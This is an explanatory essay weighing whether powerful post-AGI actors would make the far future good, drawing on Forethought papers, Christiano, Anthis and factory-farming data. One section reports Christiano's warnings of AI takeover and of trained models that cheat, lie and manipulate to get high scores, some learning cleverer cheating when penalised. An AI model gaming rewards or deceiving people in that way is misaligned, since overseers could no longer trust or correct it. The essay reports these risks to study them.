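# Would powerful actors who pursue their own values make the long-term future better or worse?

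## The question and the ideas needed to discuss it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can do. If somebody builds it, some people, organisations or AI systems may become able to shape the far future largely as they choose. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether that would be good. An actor able to end disease and settle other stars could build something like a utopia, or its cruelty, vanity or carelessness could affect far more lives than any past tyrant ruled. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the arrival of advanced AI might go, considers a dictator at the head of a global regime that never falls. The resulting society could be anywhere from the worst possible to the best possible, depending mainly on what the dictator wanted.

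The dispute is about value-optimisers, meaning actors that work deliberately and effectively to make the world match their own values, whatever those values are. A saint and a fanatic would both qualify if each had a plan and a million AI workers to carry it out. A government that only reacts to crises would not, however much it controls. Some futures may have no value-optimisers, because competition shaped the outcome and nobody chose it.

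### Who would hold the power, and why it might last

The post-AGI stakeholders are the people, organisations, states or AI systems that control resources and decisions once AGI exists. Nobody knows who they will be. Power might stay widely spread, with billions of citizens each relying on AI assistants for advice and getting things done. Or a state, an alliance of states, a world government or the owners of a leading AI company might hold most of it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) compares a toy world of ten billion people with equal shares to one in which a single decision-maker owns everything, and most guesses about the real future fall between those two. The stakeholders needn't be human, since people could hand control to AI systems or lose it to them.

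These actors are so different that evidence about one may be a poor guide to another. What billionaires do with their money is relevant to what the owners of an AI company would do. It is less relevant to a coalition of governments, and it may be irrelevant to an AI system whose goals came from training.

Earlier rulers had limited influence over the long-term future because they died, couldn't settle what the next generation would value, and left their institutions to people with other ideas. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that AGI could remove all of these limits. An AI system trained to uphold a constitution could enforce it indefinitely, and its keepers could periodically reload the original version to check that later ones hadn't drifted. Digital minds wouldn't age, and medicine might stop people from ageing too. Whoever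 designed new minds could choose their values. People might also edit their own convictions, so that a zealot could ensure that no future evidence would change his faith. The shocks that used to upset long-term plans could also become rarer, since a society that has discovered nearly everything faces no further technological upheavals and a global hegemon has no foreign rivals.

The usual name for the result is lock-in, a state in which some feature of civilisation, such as whose values rule, stays fixed for a very long time. In the same Forethought essay, MacAskill calls the word awkward because it suggests that people are trapped, whereas in some of the central cases the people in charge could change course whenever they liked but never want to. A locked-in society can also keep changing in other ways. MacAskill prefers the definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman,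 in which a feature locks in when a wide range of possible long-run outcomes shrinks to a much narrower one. For example, if either the United States or China became the global hegemon after AGI, the winner's system of government might change many times afterwards, but the contest could still have settled a good deal about how the long run turns out. On this definition, lock-in is a matter of degree, with no sharp line between it and the ordinary way the past constrains the future.

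### Better than nothing, and near the best

People who ask whether the future will go well often conflate two questions. One is whether the future will be net good, meaning better than the empty future that would follow extinction. The other is whether it will be near-best, meaning close to the best that was feasible. Someone can be confident that the future will be net good and still not know whether it will be near-best.

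Comparing futures on both counts requires a measure of how good they are. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse at Forethought, provides one. It assigns 0 to extinction with no morally valuable successor to humanity, and 1 to the best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. The value of any other future is set by finding a gamble between the best feasible future and extinction that is exactly as good as having that future for certain. The chance of the best feasible future in that gamble is the future's value. For example, a future has a value of 0.8 if it is exactly as good as an 80% chance of the best feasible future and a 20% chance of extinction.

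A future worth more than 0.5 counts as mostly-great, and one worth more than 0.9 counts as near-best. These thresholds are only labels, so going from 0.1 to 0.2 adds as much value as going from 0.45 to 0.55, even though only the second change crosses a threshold.

The two questions can have very different answers for the same future. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe one they call common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Negotiation has replaced war, nature on Earth has recovered, and neither animals nor digital beings suffer much. The answer to the net-good question here is about as strong a yes as possible.

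How close common-sense utopia comes to the best feasible future depends on one's moral view. Someone who thinks that freedom and abundance are most of what matters will probably put it above 0.5. Someone who thinks that twice as many flourishing lives are twice as good will put it far lower, because it occupies a single solar system when some 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's eventual reach. Forethought calculates that, on this second view, even an ideal society filling the whole Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. Common-sense utopia would achieve far less than that, though it would still be a wonderful place to live.

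Moorhouse and MacAskill point out an uncomfortable consequence of this way of measuring. If common-sense utopia is worth less than half as much as the best future, then a gamble with a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. This conclusion conflicts with common sense. The Forethought paper on existential risk describes a related intuition that no future could be good enough to justify giving up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Taken literally, this intuition requires only that common-sense utopia be worth at least a thousandth of any better future. Someone could value it at 1% of the best future, consider it a dreadful waste of potential, and still be right to refuse the gamble.

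The distinction also affects which problems are worth working on. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of getting through this century without extinction or a comparable disaster, and that if it does, the future will be worth 10% as much as the best possible one. His own estimates are close to these. The expected value of the future is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08, where the best possible future is worth 1. Removing all risk of disaster would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. These figures illustrate the size of the two problems and don't show that either can be solved. MacAskill thinks that improving the futures in which humanity survives is probably the less tractable of the two.

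A future can also be worth less than nothing, if the bad in it outweighs the good. After allowing for uncertainty about which moral view is right, MacAskill tentatively gives bads such as suffering between four and ten times the weight of goods such as happiness. At a weight of ten, one unit of suffering for every ten of happiness would bring the future's total value to zero. So whether a future is net good isn't a trivial question either, even if most lives in it go well.

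The scale applies only to moral views that can rank any two prospects, including gambles, and whose rankings satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory. Some views hold that certain outcomes can't be compared, and for them "half as good as the best" may have no meaning. But the scale doesn't presuppose consequentialism, the doctrine that only outcomes make acts right or wrong, because a person can rank outcomes and still think it wrong to lie or kill to bring about the better one. It doesn't presuppose objective moral facts either. MacAskill suggests that sceptics about such facts can replace "the correct moral view" with the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection.

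### How much an actor wants, and what it aims at

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the people who make society's decisions after AGI to be millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. How these people would use that wealth depends on how quickly their wants are satisfied as they get richer.

A want has diminishing returns when each further unit of a resource adds less value than the one before. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The gamble pays $50 on average, so an actor that cared equally about every dollar would take it. Suppose instead that the actor values each amount of money at its square root. Then the certain $40 is worth about 6.3 and the gamble is worth half of 10, or 5, so the actor takes the $40.

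Someone has linear preferences if they value twice the resources twice as much, without limit. For example, somebody who wants 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000 years has linear preferences over years of bliss. Moral views can be linear too. The person who thought twice as many flourishing lives would be twice as good held a linear view of value, which is why common-sense utopia rated so poorly on that view.

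Most people presumably have wants of both kinds, and it takes great wealth to pull them apart. The Forethought note on moral public goods has a model that makes this easy to see. Each person gets a value of √x from spending x dollars on ordinary comforts, and 0.025y from spending y dollars on simulated copies of themselves. The next dollar of comforts therefore adds 1/(2√x). For someone who has spent $100 on comforts so far, that comes to 0.05, which is twice what a dollar's worth of copies would add, so the person keeps buying comforts. At $400 the two are equal. Every dollar after that goes on copies. A sole ruler with $100 trillion would spend $400 on comforts and the rest on copies of the ruler. (The model also includes a good that everybody values very slightly, and the ruler never buys any of it.)

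The dollar figures are arbitrary, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Once an actor is rich enough, nearly all the money goes to the wants whose returns diminish most slowly, whether or not those wants are generous.

Even a generous actor may not be aiming at the good as such. Someone who aims at the good as such wants whatever is in fact best, and is ready to change course on learning what that is. Philosophers call this wanting the good "de dicto", and contrast it with wanting a particular thing that happens to be good, or "de re". The Forethought essay on convergence gives the example of Alice, who wants to help the poor. Suppose she comes to believe that something else would do more good. If she changes her plans, she was aiming at the good as such, at least in part. If she doesn't, she wanted to help the poor and merely happened to think that this was also best.

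The second Alice's attitude is respectable. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone buying a birthday present for a partner while suspecting that, after countless years of ethical reflection, the buyer would spend the money differently. Most people would probably buy the present anyway. Today the two Alices would do much the same things, since better health and less poverty are good on almost any moral outlook. They would act differently if each controlled a galaxy. The first would want to find out how best to use it, while the second would already have a plan. Both could be value-optimisers, and so could a ruler who only wanted more shrines built in their own honour.

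### Three positions

Optimists hold that those who shape the long run will mostly prefer good to bad and will be able to act on that preference. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in *Why might the future be good?* (2013), adds that patient, altruistic values should gain influence over time. Pessimists hold that power magnifies the faults of whoever has it, so self-interest, short-sightedness and corner-cutting would do more damage as capabilities grew. A third view, which owes most to MacAskill and Moorhouse, is that the best futures are such a narrow target that even well-meaning actors would probably miss most of the value available, even if the world they made was pleasant.

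## The optimistic case: those who shape the future will mostly want it to be good

The simplest argument for optimism is that technology lets humans impose more of their will on the universe, and that humans tend to want good more than bad. Anthis (2022) calls this "value through intent" in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*.

Those two premises aren't quite enough. A farmer who keeps hens in cages wants cheap eggs, which is a harmless thing to want, and the hens suffer anyway. The argument needs a premise about side effects as well. In full it runs:

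1. As technology advances, more of what happens in the world happens because somebody with power wanted it.
2. What people with power want is, on balance, good.
3. Their actions don't have side effects bad enough to cancel the good they intend.
4. So the future will contain more good than bad, and it should improve as technology does.

Anthis, a co-founder of the research group Sentience Institute, lists this argument among some two dozen considerations and doubts that together they justify much optimism. He scored each one and tried several ways of combining the scores. Humanity's spread through space came out highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. The scores are subjective, and Anthis advises treating them with great caution.

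He also questions how much control people really gain. Companies and governments develop their own incentives, so even a society of kind people may not get what its members want. On the other hand, better tools make kindness easier. Someone who finds a badly injured stranger can now call an ambulance instead of carrying them home and nursing them. Which effect will be larger is an empirical question, and after AGI much of the answer will depend on whether AI systems do what their owners intend.

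### Few people want bad things for their own sake

The main support for the claim that people want good more than bad is an asymmetry that MacAskill described in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). People sometimes do good for its own sake, but they hardly ever do bad for its own sake. Even the people behind the worst atrocities were mostly after something else, and MacAskill suspects that sadists are partly after power and status.

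In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, MacAskill argued that it is easier to imagine how a near-best world might come about than how the worst possible one would. People could get past the main dangers, deliberate for a long time, and then build what they have concluded is best. The worst possible world would require everyone to get together and decide to make things as bad as they could. MacAskill finds this argument powerful, but in the same interview he called the evidence on whether the future will be good pretty weak overall, and he thought humanity might well squander almost all the value within its reach.

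MacAskill gives bads more weight than goods, so the asymmetry in what people want has to be large enough to make up for that. If bads count ten times as much as goods, and both sides are equally efficient at getting what they want, the people who want good for its own sake need more than ten times the resources of those who want bad for its own sake. They may well have that much, since plenty of shoppers pay extra for eggs or chocolate that they believe involved less cruelty, and no comparable group pays extra for more cruelty.

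In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) accept the asymmetry in motives but deny that much follows from it about the future as a whole. Even if the best future is much more likely than the worst, some moderately bad future might be more likely than either. As an invented example, suppose the best future is worth 100 and has a 5% chance, while the worst is worth −1,000 and has a 0.1% chance. The best is fifty times as likely, and together they add 5 − 1 = 4 to the expected value. If the remaining 94.9% chance is of futures worth −5 on average, those subtract about 4.7, making the total negative.

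Persson and Savulescu also have a reason to expect the middle of the range to be bad: harming is easier than helping. Anyone with a car could kill or injure a crowd of people this afternoon, but hardly anyone could save that many. Bodies and ecosystems depend on many parts working together, so damage to any one part can make the whole fail. People who pursue modest benefits for themselves and their families can therefore do great damage as a side effect or by mistake. They could even create a hellish world by accident, whereas creating a paradise would take deliberate effort.

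This seems right as a criticism of the inference. Motives are good evidence about futures that somebody would have to create on purpose, but much weaker evidence about futures that nobody planned. An optimist can reply that drivers and crowds are a poor model for an actor with superhuman help, who could build and repair things as well as break them. But that reply relies on the actor's competence, which good motives don't guarantee.

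### Lazy people and powerless minds

Some optimists therefore try to defend the premise about side effects directly. In *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, West (2017) describes changing his mind about this while talking with a friend. He had taken factory farming as a sign of where technology leads. Farmers used to let chickens outdoors part of the time because the birds otherwise ran short of vitamin D. Once chemists could make the vitamin, farmers could keep chickens inside all their lives, and antibiotics let them pack the birds more tightly.

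The friend answered that people are lazy, not evil. They tolerate suffering when it saves them effort, and the methods that save the most effort will eventually involve no suffering. Tractors and trucks replaced mules because they worked better, regardless of whether anyone cared about the mules. Lab-grown meat may one day undercut farmed meat in the same way, and robots that pick cocoa don't have to be conscious. People will also pay a little to avoid cruelty, so they should avoid more of it as the price of doing so falls.

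The weak step is the assumption that efficient methods don't involve suffering. For example, the easiest way to fill a realistic historical game with convincing characters might be to simulate conscious ones, which would be cruel. Learning might also work better in minds that can suffer. West accepted that the more uses consciousness and suffering have, the weaker his argument becomes. How many uses they have is a factual question that nobody has answered yet.

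In 2018, Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz made a more detailed case as part of an argument that preventing human extinction is worthwhile. They compare what future actors will want with what we would want after ideal reflection. The two could be parallel, meaning future actors value what we would value; anti-parallel, meaning they seek exactly what we would want to avoid; or orthogonal, meaning each side is indifferent to what the other cares about.

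Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that anti-parallel preferences are the least likely. An actor could want so many different things that values which drift away from ours will probably end up unrelated to ours, not exactly opposed to them. An AI system that wanted only paperclips would have nothing against flourishing lives, just as we have nothing against paperclips. If future actors have a mixture of parallel and orthogonal preferences, the future will be positive on average, so long as the indifferent actors do no harm on average.

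That is a big condition. The beings most at risk are those that powerful actors create for some purpose and don't otherwise care about, such as farm animals, digital workers or characters in a simulation. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that the side effects on such beings average out to zero, because we know so little about how future actors will make and use them. Chickens are a bad precedent, because farmers have bred and housed them for output and their welfare has suffered.

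The stronger part of their case doesn't need the average to be zero. Minds created to be happy could contain far more happiness for the same resources than minds built for work would contain of either happiness or suffering. In humans, for example, only about 20% of the body's energy goes to the brain, only some of that supports conscious experience, and very little of the experience is the best a person ever has. So a small amount of deliberate generosity might outweigh a lot of incidental suffering. Someone who created minds in order to hurt them, out of cruelty or to carry out a threat, could do so just as efficiently. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect this to be much rarer, so their argument still depends on the asymmetry in motives.

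They conclude that human expansion into space looks good on most moral views that count only welfare, though not an overwhelming majority, and bad on views that give strong priority to preventing suffering. They expect most of the badness to be in futures that indifferent or malicious agents control.

### Whether a civilisation can be kind and still keep up

All this assumes that actors with decent aims will hold much of the power. They might instead lose to power-maximisers, who want growth and resources for their own sake and use none of those resources to make anyone happy. Shulman (2012), in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, estimated how large a disadvantage actors who do use resources this way would have in a race to settle the universe.

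Shulman imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start spreading at the same time. The Eudaimonians like to turn star systems into homes for people with rich, happy lives, while the Locusts care only about spreading as fast as possible. The Locusts need not end up with nearly everything, because the Eudaimonians can put off building homes. They can expand at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies within range, and only then start using what they have claimed.

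The Eudaimonians' only disadvantage along the way is that they must carry instructions for later. A self-replicating probe would already need an AI system, star charts and a vast library of engineering knowledge. Shulman guesses that an order to create happy lives eventually might add one part in a billion to the stored data and, since the probe also carries engines, fuel and shielding, slow it by one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind while the Locusts travelled 10 billion light years, which would matter less than chance differences in the spacing of stars.

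Because the universe is expanding, only galaxies within a few billion light years are reachable, and the race ends before this tiny gap matters. In an endless universe, the gap would grow until the Locusts surrounded their rivals. Shulman also expects the probes' goals to drift little, because computers can compare spare copies and correct errors in a way that genes can't. If each civilisation ended up with half the universe, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had it all.

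The economist Robin Hanson agreed in the comments that this strategy could work, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control to compete as hard as possible for so long and then stop. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Another commenter asked whether the Eudaimonians could defend what they had claimed. Shulman thought the distances between stars would help the defenders, and that a civilisation under threat could use up its resources quickly instead of saving them for trillions of years.

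The speed penalty is a guess, but even if it were a million times larger, the Eudaimonians would be only 10,000 light years behind after 10 billion, so the conclusion would not change much. The conclusion depends more on the assumption that they can write their values into a machine and rely on those values to survive the journey.

### Christiano's argument of 2013

Shulman takes the two civilisations' aims as given. In *Why might the future be good?* (February 2013), Christiano asks which aims will gain influence over the very long run. He first describes two ways a good future might come about. In one, people want the best for themselves, bargain with each other, and end up with a world that is good to live in. In the other, some people have altruistic values and use their influence to make the world good.

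Today, someone who believes in the bargaining picture should care about efficient markets, competent governments and a society that keeps running smoothly, while someone who believes in the altruistic picture should care more about what future people will value and how much influence the altruists among them will have. Christiano thinks the balance between the two depends on how common altruism will be and how much more good altruistic spending does than selfish spending.

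Christiano disagrees with the common assumption that competition will gradually eliminate altruism, because any actor with plans for the distant future has the same reasons to survive and gather resources. If an altruist wants to fill the universe with happy people and a rival wants to fill it with copies of himself, the altruist will also expand first, or join with others to stop the rival, and use his share to make people happy later. This is close to what people now call the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that actors with good values can copy any rival's strategy and so have no built-in disadvantage.

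History doesn't look much like that, and Christiano offers two explanations. The first is that animals, including humans, seldom choose what to do by working backwards from a distant goal. They have drives to eat, breed and acquire things, and these drives spread without anyone planning it. Organisations are similar. A company that pursues growth for its own sake will grow more easily than a charity that has to justify each expansion by how it serves the mission.

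Christiano's other explanation is that even altruists who planned for the long run have had no reliable way to pass their aims on to their children or institutions, though machine intelligence could give them one. MacAskill thinks earlier rulers had the same problem.

Once actors can plan ahead and copy their values faithfully, Christiano expects selection to favour patience. Patient investors end up richer, people who care about the future may have more children in order to influence it, and some political actors will try to shape government a century from now while others try to win today. Compound growth can make this effect large. Suppose two groups earn the same return on their wealth, but one reinvests everything while the other spends 2% of its wealth each year on itself. If the patient group starts with 1% of all wealth, it will own about 7% after one century and 81% after three.

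But patient actors aren't necessarily altruistic. A dynasty saving to build the largest possible pyramid would benefit just as much from compounding. Altruists might do worse than the dynasty if, as Anthis suggests, they spend their money helping people who are alive now. Crawford's *Should we expect the future to be good?* (2024) challenges Christiano's reasoning with a model of how different groups' shares of a population change over time.

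Christiano's case for optimism therefore depends on people's long-term preferences, which he thinks are fairly benign for several reasons. People tend to reason about the far future in a more public-spirited way than they do about next week. Most would rather act on considered values than lock in hasty ones. Even those who care most about their own family or nation usually have some sense of fairness, and few would want a large fraction of civilisation's resources for themselves. People's concern also tends to widen once they have met their basic needs. Christiano admits that he draws these impressions mainly from academics and intellectuals, who may be unusual.

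Christiano estimates that a world shaped by humanity's long-term interests, if people bargained successfully, would be worse than one shaped by his own values, perhaps by a factor of 10 but probably not by a factor of 1,000. He calls this only modestly worse. A factor of 10 would still mean losing nine-tenths of the value he could have hoped for, so if his own values would have produced the best feasible future, the result would be worth 0.1, well short of mostly-great. Christiano was optimistic compared with people who expected a future empty of value, but his estimate doesn't imply that humanity will get most of what is possible.

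### How much good could 1% do?

Christiano claims that altruists could be responsible for most of the value in the world even if they controlled only 1% of its resources. Selfish people, he argues, have little incentive to produce what he thinks matters most. They might make good lives for themselves, but they have no particular reason to create many new people or ensure that later generations are capable of happiness. Without altruists, most resources might go to machines that experience nothing, or to minds that crave survival but take no joy in it.

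Whether 1% is enough depends on how much more value altruistic spending creates than ordinary spending. Suppose altruists control a share *a* of resources, a unit of ordinary spending creates 1 unit of value, and a unit of altruistic spending creates *k*. The altruists' share of the total value is then *ak* / (*ak* + 1 − *a*). The table uses *a* = 0.01, and its last column compares the total value with what the same resources would produce if altruists controlled all of them.

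| Value of altruistic spending per unit (*k*) | Altruists' share of all value | Total value, compared with a world where altruists control everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% |
| 10 | 9% | 11% |
| 99 | 50% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 1.0% |

So if altruists have 1% of resources, the claim is true if their spending is more than 99 times as effective as other spending. If they had 10%, more than 9 times would be enough. Christiano wrote only that altruistic preferences create many times more value, which could mean a factor of 10, and that would be too little for a group with 1%. A factor of 1,000 is plausible on a view where twice as many happy lives are twice as good, since someone who tries to create as many as possible could easily create many more than someone who isn't trying.

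The last column gives less reason for optimism. If altruists hold 1% of resources but produce most of the value, the world has at most about 2% of the value it would have if altruists held everything. The more effective altruistic spending is, the more value is lost when others hold the remaining 99%. Such a world could be clearly good on balance and still fall far short of the best possible. Christiano's answer is that patience should raise the altruists' share well above 1%, but this relies more heavily on his argument about selection.

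The model's result also depends on ordinary spending creating some value. If each unit of ordinary spending instead did one unit of harm, for example through careless treatment of powerless minds, altruists with 1% of the spending would need to do more than 99 units of good per unit spent to bring the total above zero. If it did two units of harm, they would need to do more than 198.

### Where the reader's own values come in

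Much of the optimistic case concerns questions of fact, though they are hard to answer. They include whether people will gain more control over what happens, whether cheap methods will involve suffering, whether machines can preserve their makers' values for millions of years, and whether patient actors will end up with most of the wealth.

How much altruistic spending can achieve depends partly on the reader's moral view. Christiano says he values outcomes roughly in proportion to the number of happy people, but he knows others who think productive lives are valuable more or less automatically. On their view, ordinary economic growth already produces most of what matters, so *k* is close to 1 and altruists with 1% of resources contribute about 1% of the value.

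Many philosophers also reject the idea that creating happy people makes the world better. In *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, a review of the book, Plant (2023) complains that MacAskill relies on the Total View, which ranks outcomes by total wellbeing, but defends it in only about four pages. Plant points out that philosophers still disagree deeply about this view, and that many find it approximately right to be indifferent about whether extra happy people exist. If they are right, filling the galaxies with happy lives would add little or no value, though a future full of miserable lives could still be terrible.

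Facts and values can be hard to separate. Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a rough model of what would happen if today's mix of humans, farm animals and wild animals spread to other planets. Total welfare was positive when they weighted each creature by its number of neurons. It was negative when they used the square root of that number, because small wild animals then counted for much more and they assumed that many of these animals suffer. People who agree on how many neurons each creature has could still disagree about which weighting to use.

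Christiano's factor of 10 also compares humanity's preferences with his own values. Someone who shares most of those values might reasonably adopt a similar estimate, but it may be far too hopeful for someone who thinks that preventing extreme suffering matters more than anything else, since they should expect humanity's preferences to match their values less closely.

### What Christiano has said since

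Ten years after the essay, Christiano described a fairly ordinary good future to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2023), in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. He expected groups of humans to keep competing economically and militarily, with AI systems doing more and more of the work. People would have less and less reason to spend their own time earning money or fighting wars. In this picture, human groups still choose the aims that the machines carry out.

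By November 2026 Christiano was mainly warning that people might lose control before they got that far. He gave three public lectures in Toronto that month, and BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens in the world. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he said that trying to stop them would be like one person trying to stop the US army. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He described all such figures as subjective opinions.

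In the lectures, published by 80,000 Hours as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano put the chance of takeover at roughly even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes they will do better, but thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. He worries that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches a model to cheat more cleverly. In an interview quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he said that a rapid jump to superintelligence would quite likely pass through a point where people could no longer control the systems they were building.

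This warning is compatible with the 2013 argument. The 2013 argument assumes that people can give their successors the values they choose, and it concerns what would follow over thousands of years. The warning is that people may build very capable successors before they know how to do that. If they do, humanity's preferences won't shape the future, so it won't matter much whether its long-term preferences were 10 times or 1,000 times worse than Christiano's.

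Selection for patience wouldn't correct the mistake either. An AI system that planned well and copied its goals faithfully would have every advantage Christiano hoped altruists would have, even if its goals were worthless. In 2013 he was already more worried about preventing disruptions to the future than about making people more altruistic. An AI takeover is a disruption that could prevent the process he was counting on from starting.

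## The pessimistic case: self-interest and indifference do more harm as power grows

Christiano fears that people will lose control of the future, but pessimists about powerful actors also worry about futures in which people keep it. Someone can do enormous harm without wanting to hurt anyone, if what they want is easier to get when others suffer and they don't care enough to get it another way. As they gain power, they get more of what they want and do more harm. Haste and corner-cutting can make things worse, but a patient and careful actor could do the same damage.

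### How a taste for cheap chicken remade the bird

Factory farming is the main evidence that self-interest and indifference do more harm as power grows. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz treat the animals' suffering as a side effect of technologies people developed because they like meat.

Harm to farmed animals is a very large side effect of people pursuing their own interests. According to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*, which uses United Nations data, people slaughtered about 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, roughly eleven for every person alive. The total rose by 1.85% that year, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Most were chickens, but the 4.2 billion ducks also outnumbered pigs, sheep and cows combined. The totals exclude fish because the United Nations records them by weight.

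Nobody keeps regular records of how many of these animals live on factory farms. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) gives estimates of 99% of farmed animals in the United States and 74% of farmed land animals worldwide, or about 23 billion at any one time. The American estimate is based on a farm census and is fairly solid, but the global one is much rougher. The Sentience Institute, which Anthis co-founded, produced both, so they aren't independent of the pessimists.

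The birds have changed too. Bennett, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *The broiler chicken as a signal of a human reconfigured biosphere*, measured chicken bones from 74 archaeological sites in London. From Roman times until about 1340, the chickens' leg bones were about as wide as those of the wild jungle fowl they descend from. The bones grew somewhat over the next three centuries, then stayed much the same until 1900. Since the mid-twentieth century, the body mass of broilers, the chickens raised for meat, has increased up to fivefold. Broilers took 10 to 12 weeks to reach market weight in the 1950s and now take 5 or 6, according to *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*.

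Breeders selected broiler chickens for fast growth and large breasts, and unintentionally caused lameness and hearts and lungs too small for the body. Bennett and colleagues cite a study in which keeping broilers until nine weeks instead of five raised their death rate sevenfold. Captive jungle fowl, by contrast, live 3 to 11 years.

Demand for cheap meat gave farmers a reason to do all this, but for a long time the birds' needs limited how far farmers could go. Vitamin supplements and antibiotics gave farmers more power over nature and removed much of that limit. Farmers' interests then diverged from the hens', and farmers' indifference to the birds did more harm than before.

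The chickens also had no way to object. Forethought's essay on convergence points out that much of the moral progress of recent centuries happened because mistreated people argued, protested, went on strike and built movements. The end of legal slavery and the spread of civil rights are therefore weak evidence about how people will treat beings that can't organise.

Factory farming may decline, but its end wouldn't show that nothing similar will happen again. Faunalytics finds that percentage growth in the number of land animals slaughtered is tending to slow, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz think it more likely than not that animal farming will shrink substantially or stop. But in a 2021 critique of their article, Anthony DiGiovanni imagines someone in 1921 predicting that moral progress would prevent any great increase in the suffering people cause. That prediction would have been badly wrong,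 even though moral progress did continue for many groups of people.

Anthis notes that factory farming supports more than one conclusion about human intentions. If the suffering is unintended, that is some evidence that people want good more than bad, but also that their good intentions matter less than optimists hope. One could also call the suffering intentional by now, since people can end it and choose not to.

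### Minds made to serve

Digital minds may be the closest future equivalent of broiler chickens. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that if software can be conscious, digital workers and simulated characters could far outnumber the people they served, in which case most of the world's happiness or suffering would be theirs.

Suppose a company runs a billion conscious programs, and a setting that makes them miserable also makes them 1% more productive. An owner who gives their welfare no weight will turn it on. The same owner would turn it on for a gain of 0.01%, so the harm can be far greater than the benefit. An owner who cared even slightly would probably leave it off. The pessimistic case is therefore strongest where people have almost no concern for those they affect, as may happen if they believe, rightly or wrongly, that software can't feel anything.

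Farmers have some reason to keep chickens healthy, because a sick chicken yields less meat. Digital servants might not have even that protection, because their designers could make them work equally well however they felt. Forethought adds that designers could ensure they never complained, or even that they enjoyed a kind of servitude that was still bad. Servants who enjoyed their servitude would be a gain if happiness is all that matters, but perhaps not if freedom and dignity matter too.

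One reader disputed Brauner and Grosse-Holz's assumption that side effects on such minds average out to zero, objecting that raising productivity usually lowers welfare, as it did for chickens. The reader added that developers who had found a good worker by testing many designs would be tempted to reuse it in harsher conditions than it was tested in. One of the two replied that the right comparison is with the mind never existing, and that a mind working in worse conditions than it was made for might still have a good life. He also agreed that this part of their case was speculative and that someone could easily reach a different conclusion.

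Anthis asks whether most future moral patients, beings whose lives can go well or badly, will also be agents that can act to protect themselves, for example by leaving. There is reason for optimism if they will, but if most are small, unfamiliar minds under someone else's control, their welfare depends on whether anyone with power happens to care.

### Lives that nobody has a selfish reason to create

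Self-interested actors can also fail to do good. If creating happy people makes the world better, the biggest loss could be that people who would have been glad to live never exist. Nobody suffers from their absence, and they can't complain about it.

Forethought gives the example of the American fertility rate, which fell below four children per woman in the late nineteenth century. If it had stayed above four, the country would now have more than a billion people. Few Americans regard the absence of those extra hundreds of millions as a tragedy, and on many moral views it isn't one. But a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing, has to regard it as an enormous loss, one caused by couples reasonably deciding to have smaller families.

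After AGI, the loss could be much greater. Someone who owned a galaxy could use a tiny part of it to live as well as anyone can. Filling the rest with happy strangers would not benefit the owner, who might leave it empty, turn it into monuments or keep it as part of a collection.

### Cruelty, revenge and fanaticism

Some people want others to suffer. Much deliberate cruelty seems justified to those who carry it out, so MacAskill's observation that people hardly ever do bad for its own sake is less reassuring than it sounds. A believer who thinks that heretics deserve endless torment sees that torment as justice. In the past, the believer could kill heretics but had to leave the endless torment to God. With conscious software and enough computing power, the believer could create it.

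Anthis lists reasons a spacefaring civilisation might create suffering, including revenge, justice and religion, as well as war games, safaris, experiments, threats and sadism. He adds that many people who committed historical atrocities claimed to have good intentions.

How much such motives matter depends on how many resources go towards them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that sadistic, hateful and vengeful preferences exist, but judge that the large majority of people's preferences about others are positive. When they estimated how much existing suffering humanity might relieve elsewhere in the universe, they assumed that future agents would devote 40 times as many resources to altruistic aims as to the opposite aims. DiGiovanni thinks no ratio above 10 can be justified. He expects the agents who spread furthest to favour the spread of life, and some of what they regard as help to increase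 suffering. Using a ratio of 10 reverses the estimate, so that humanity creates more suffering than it relieves.

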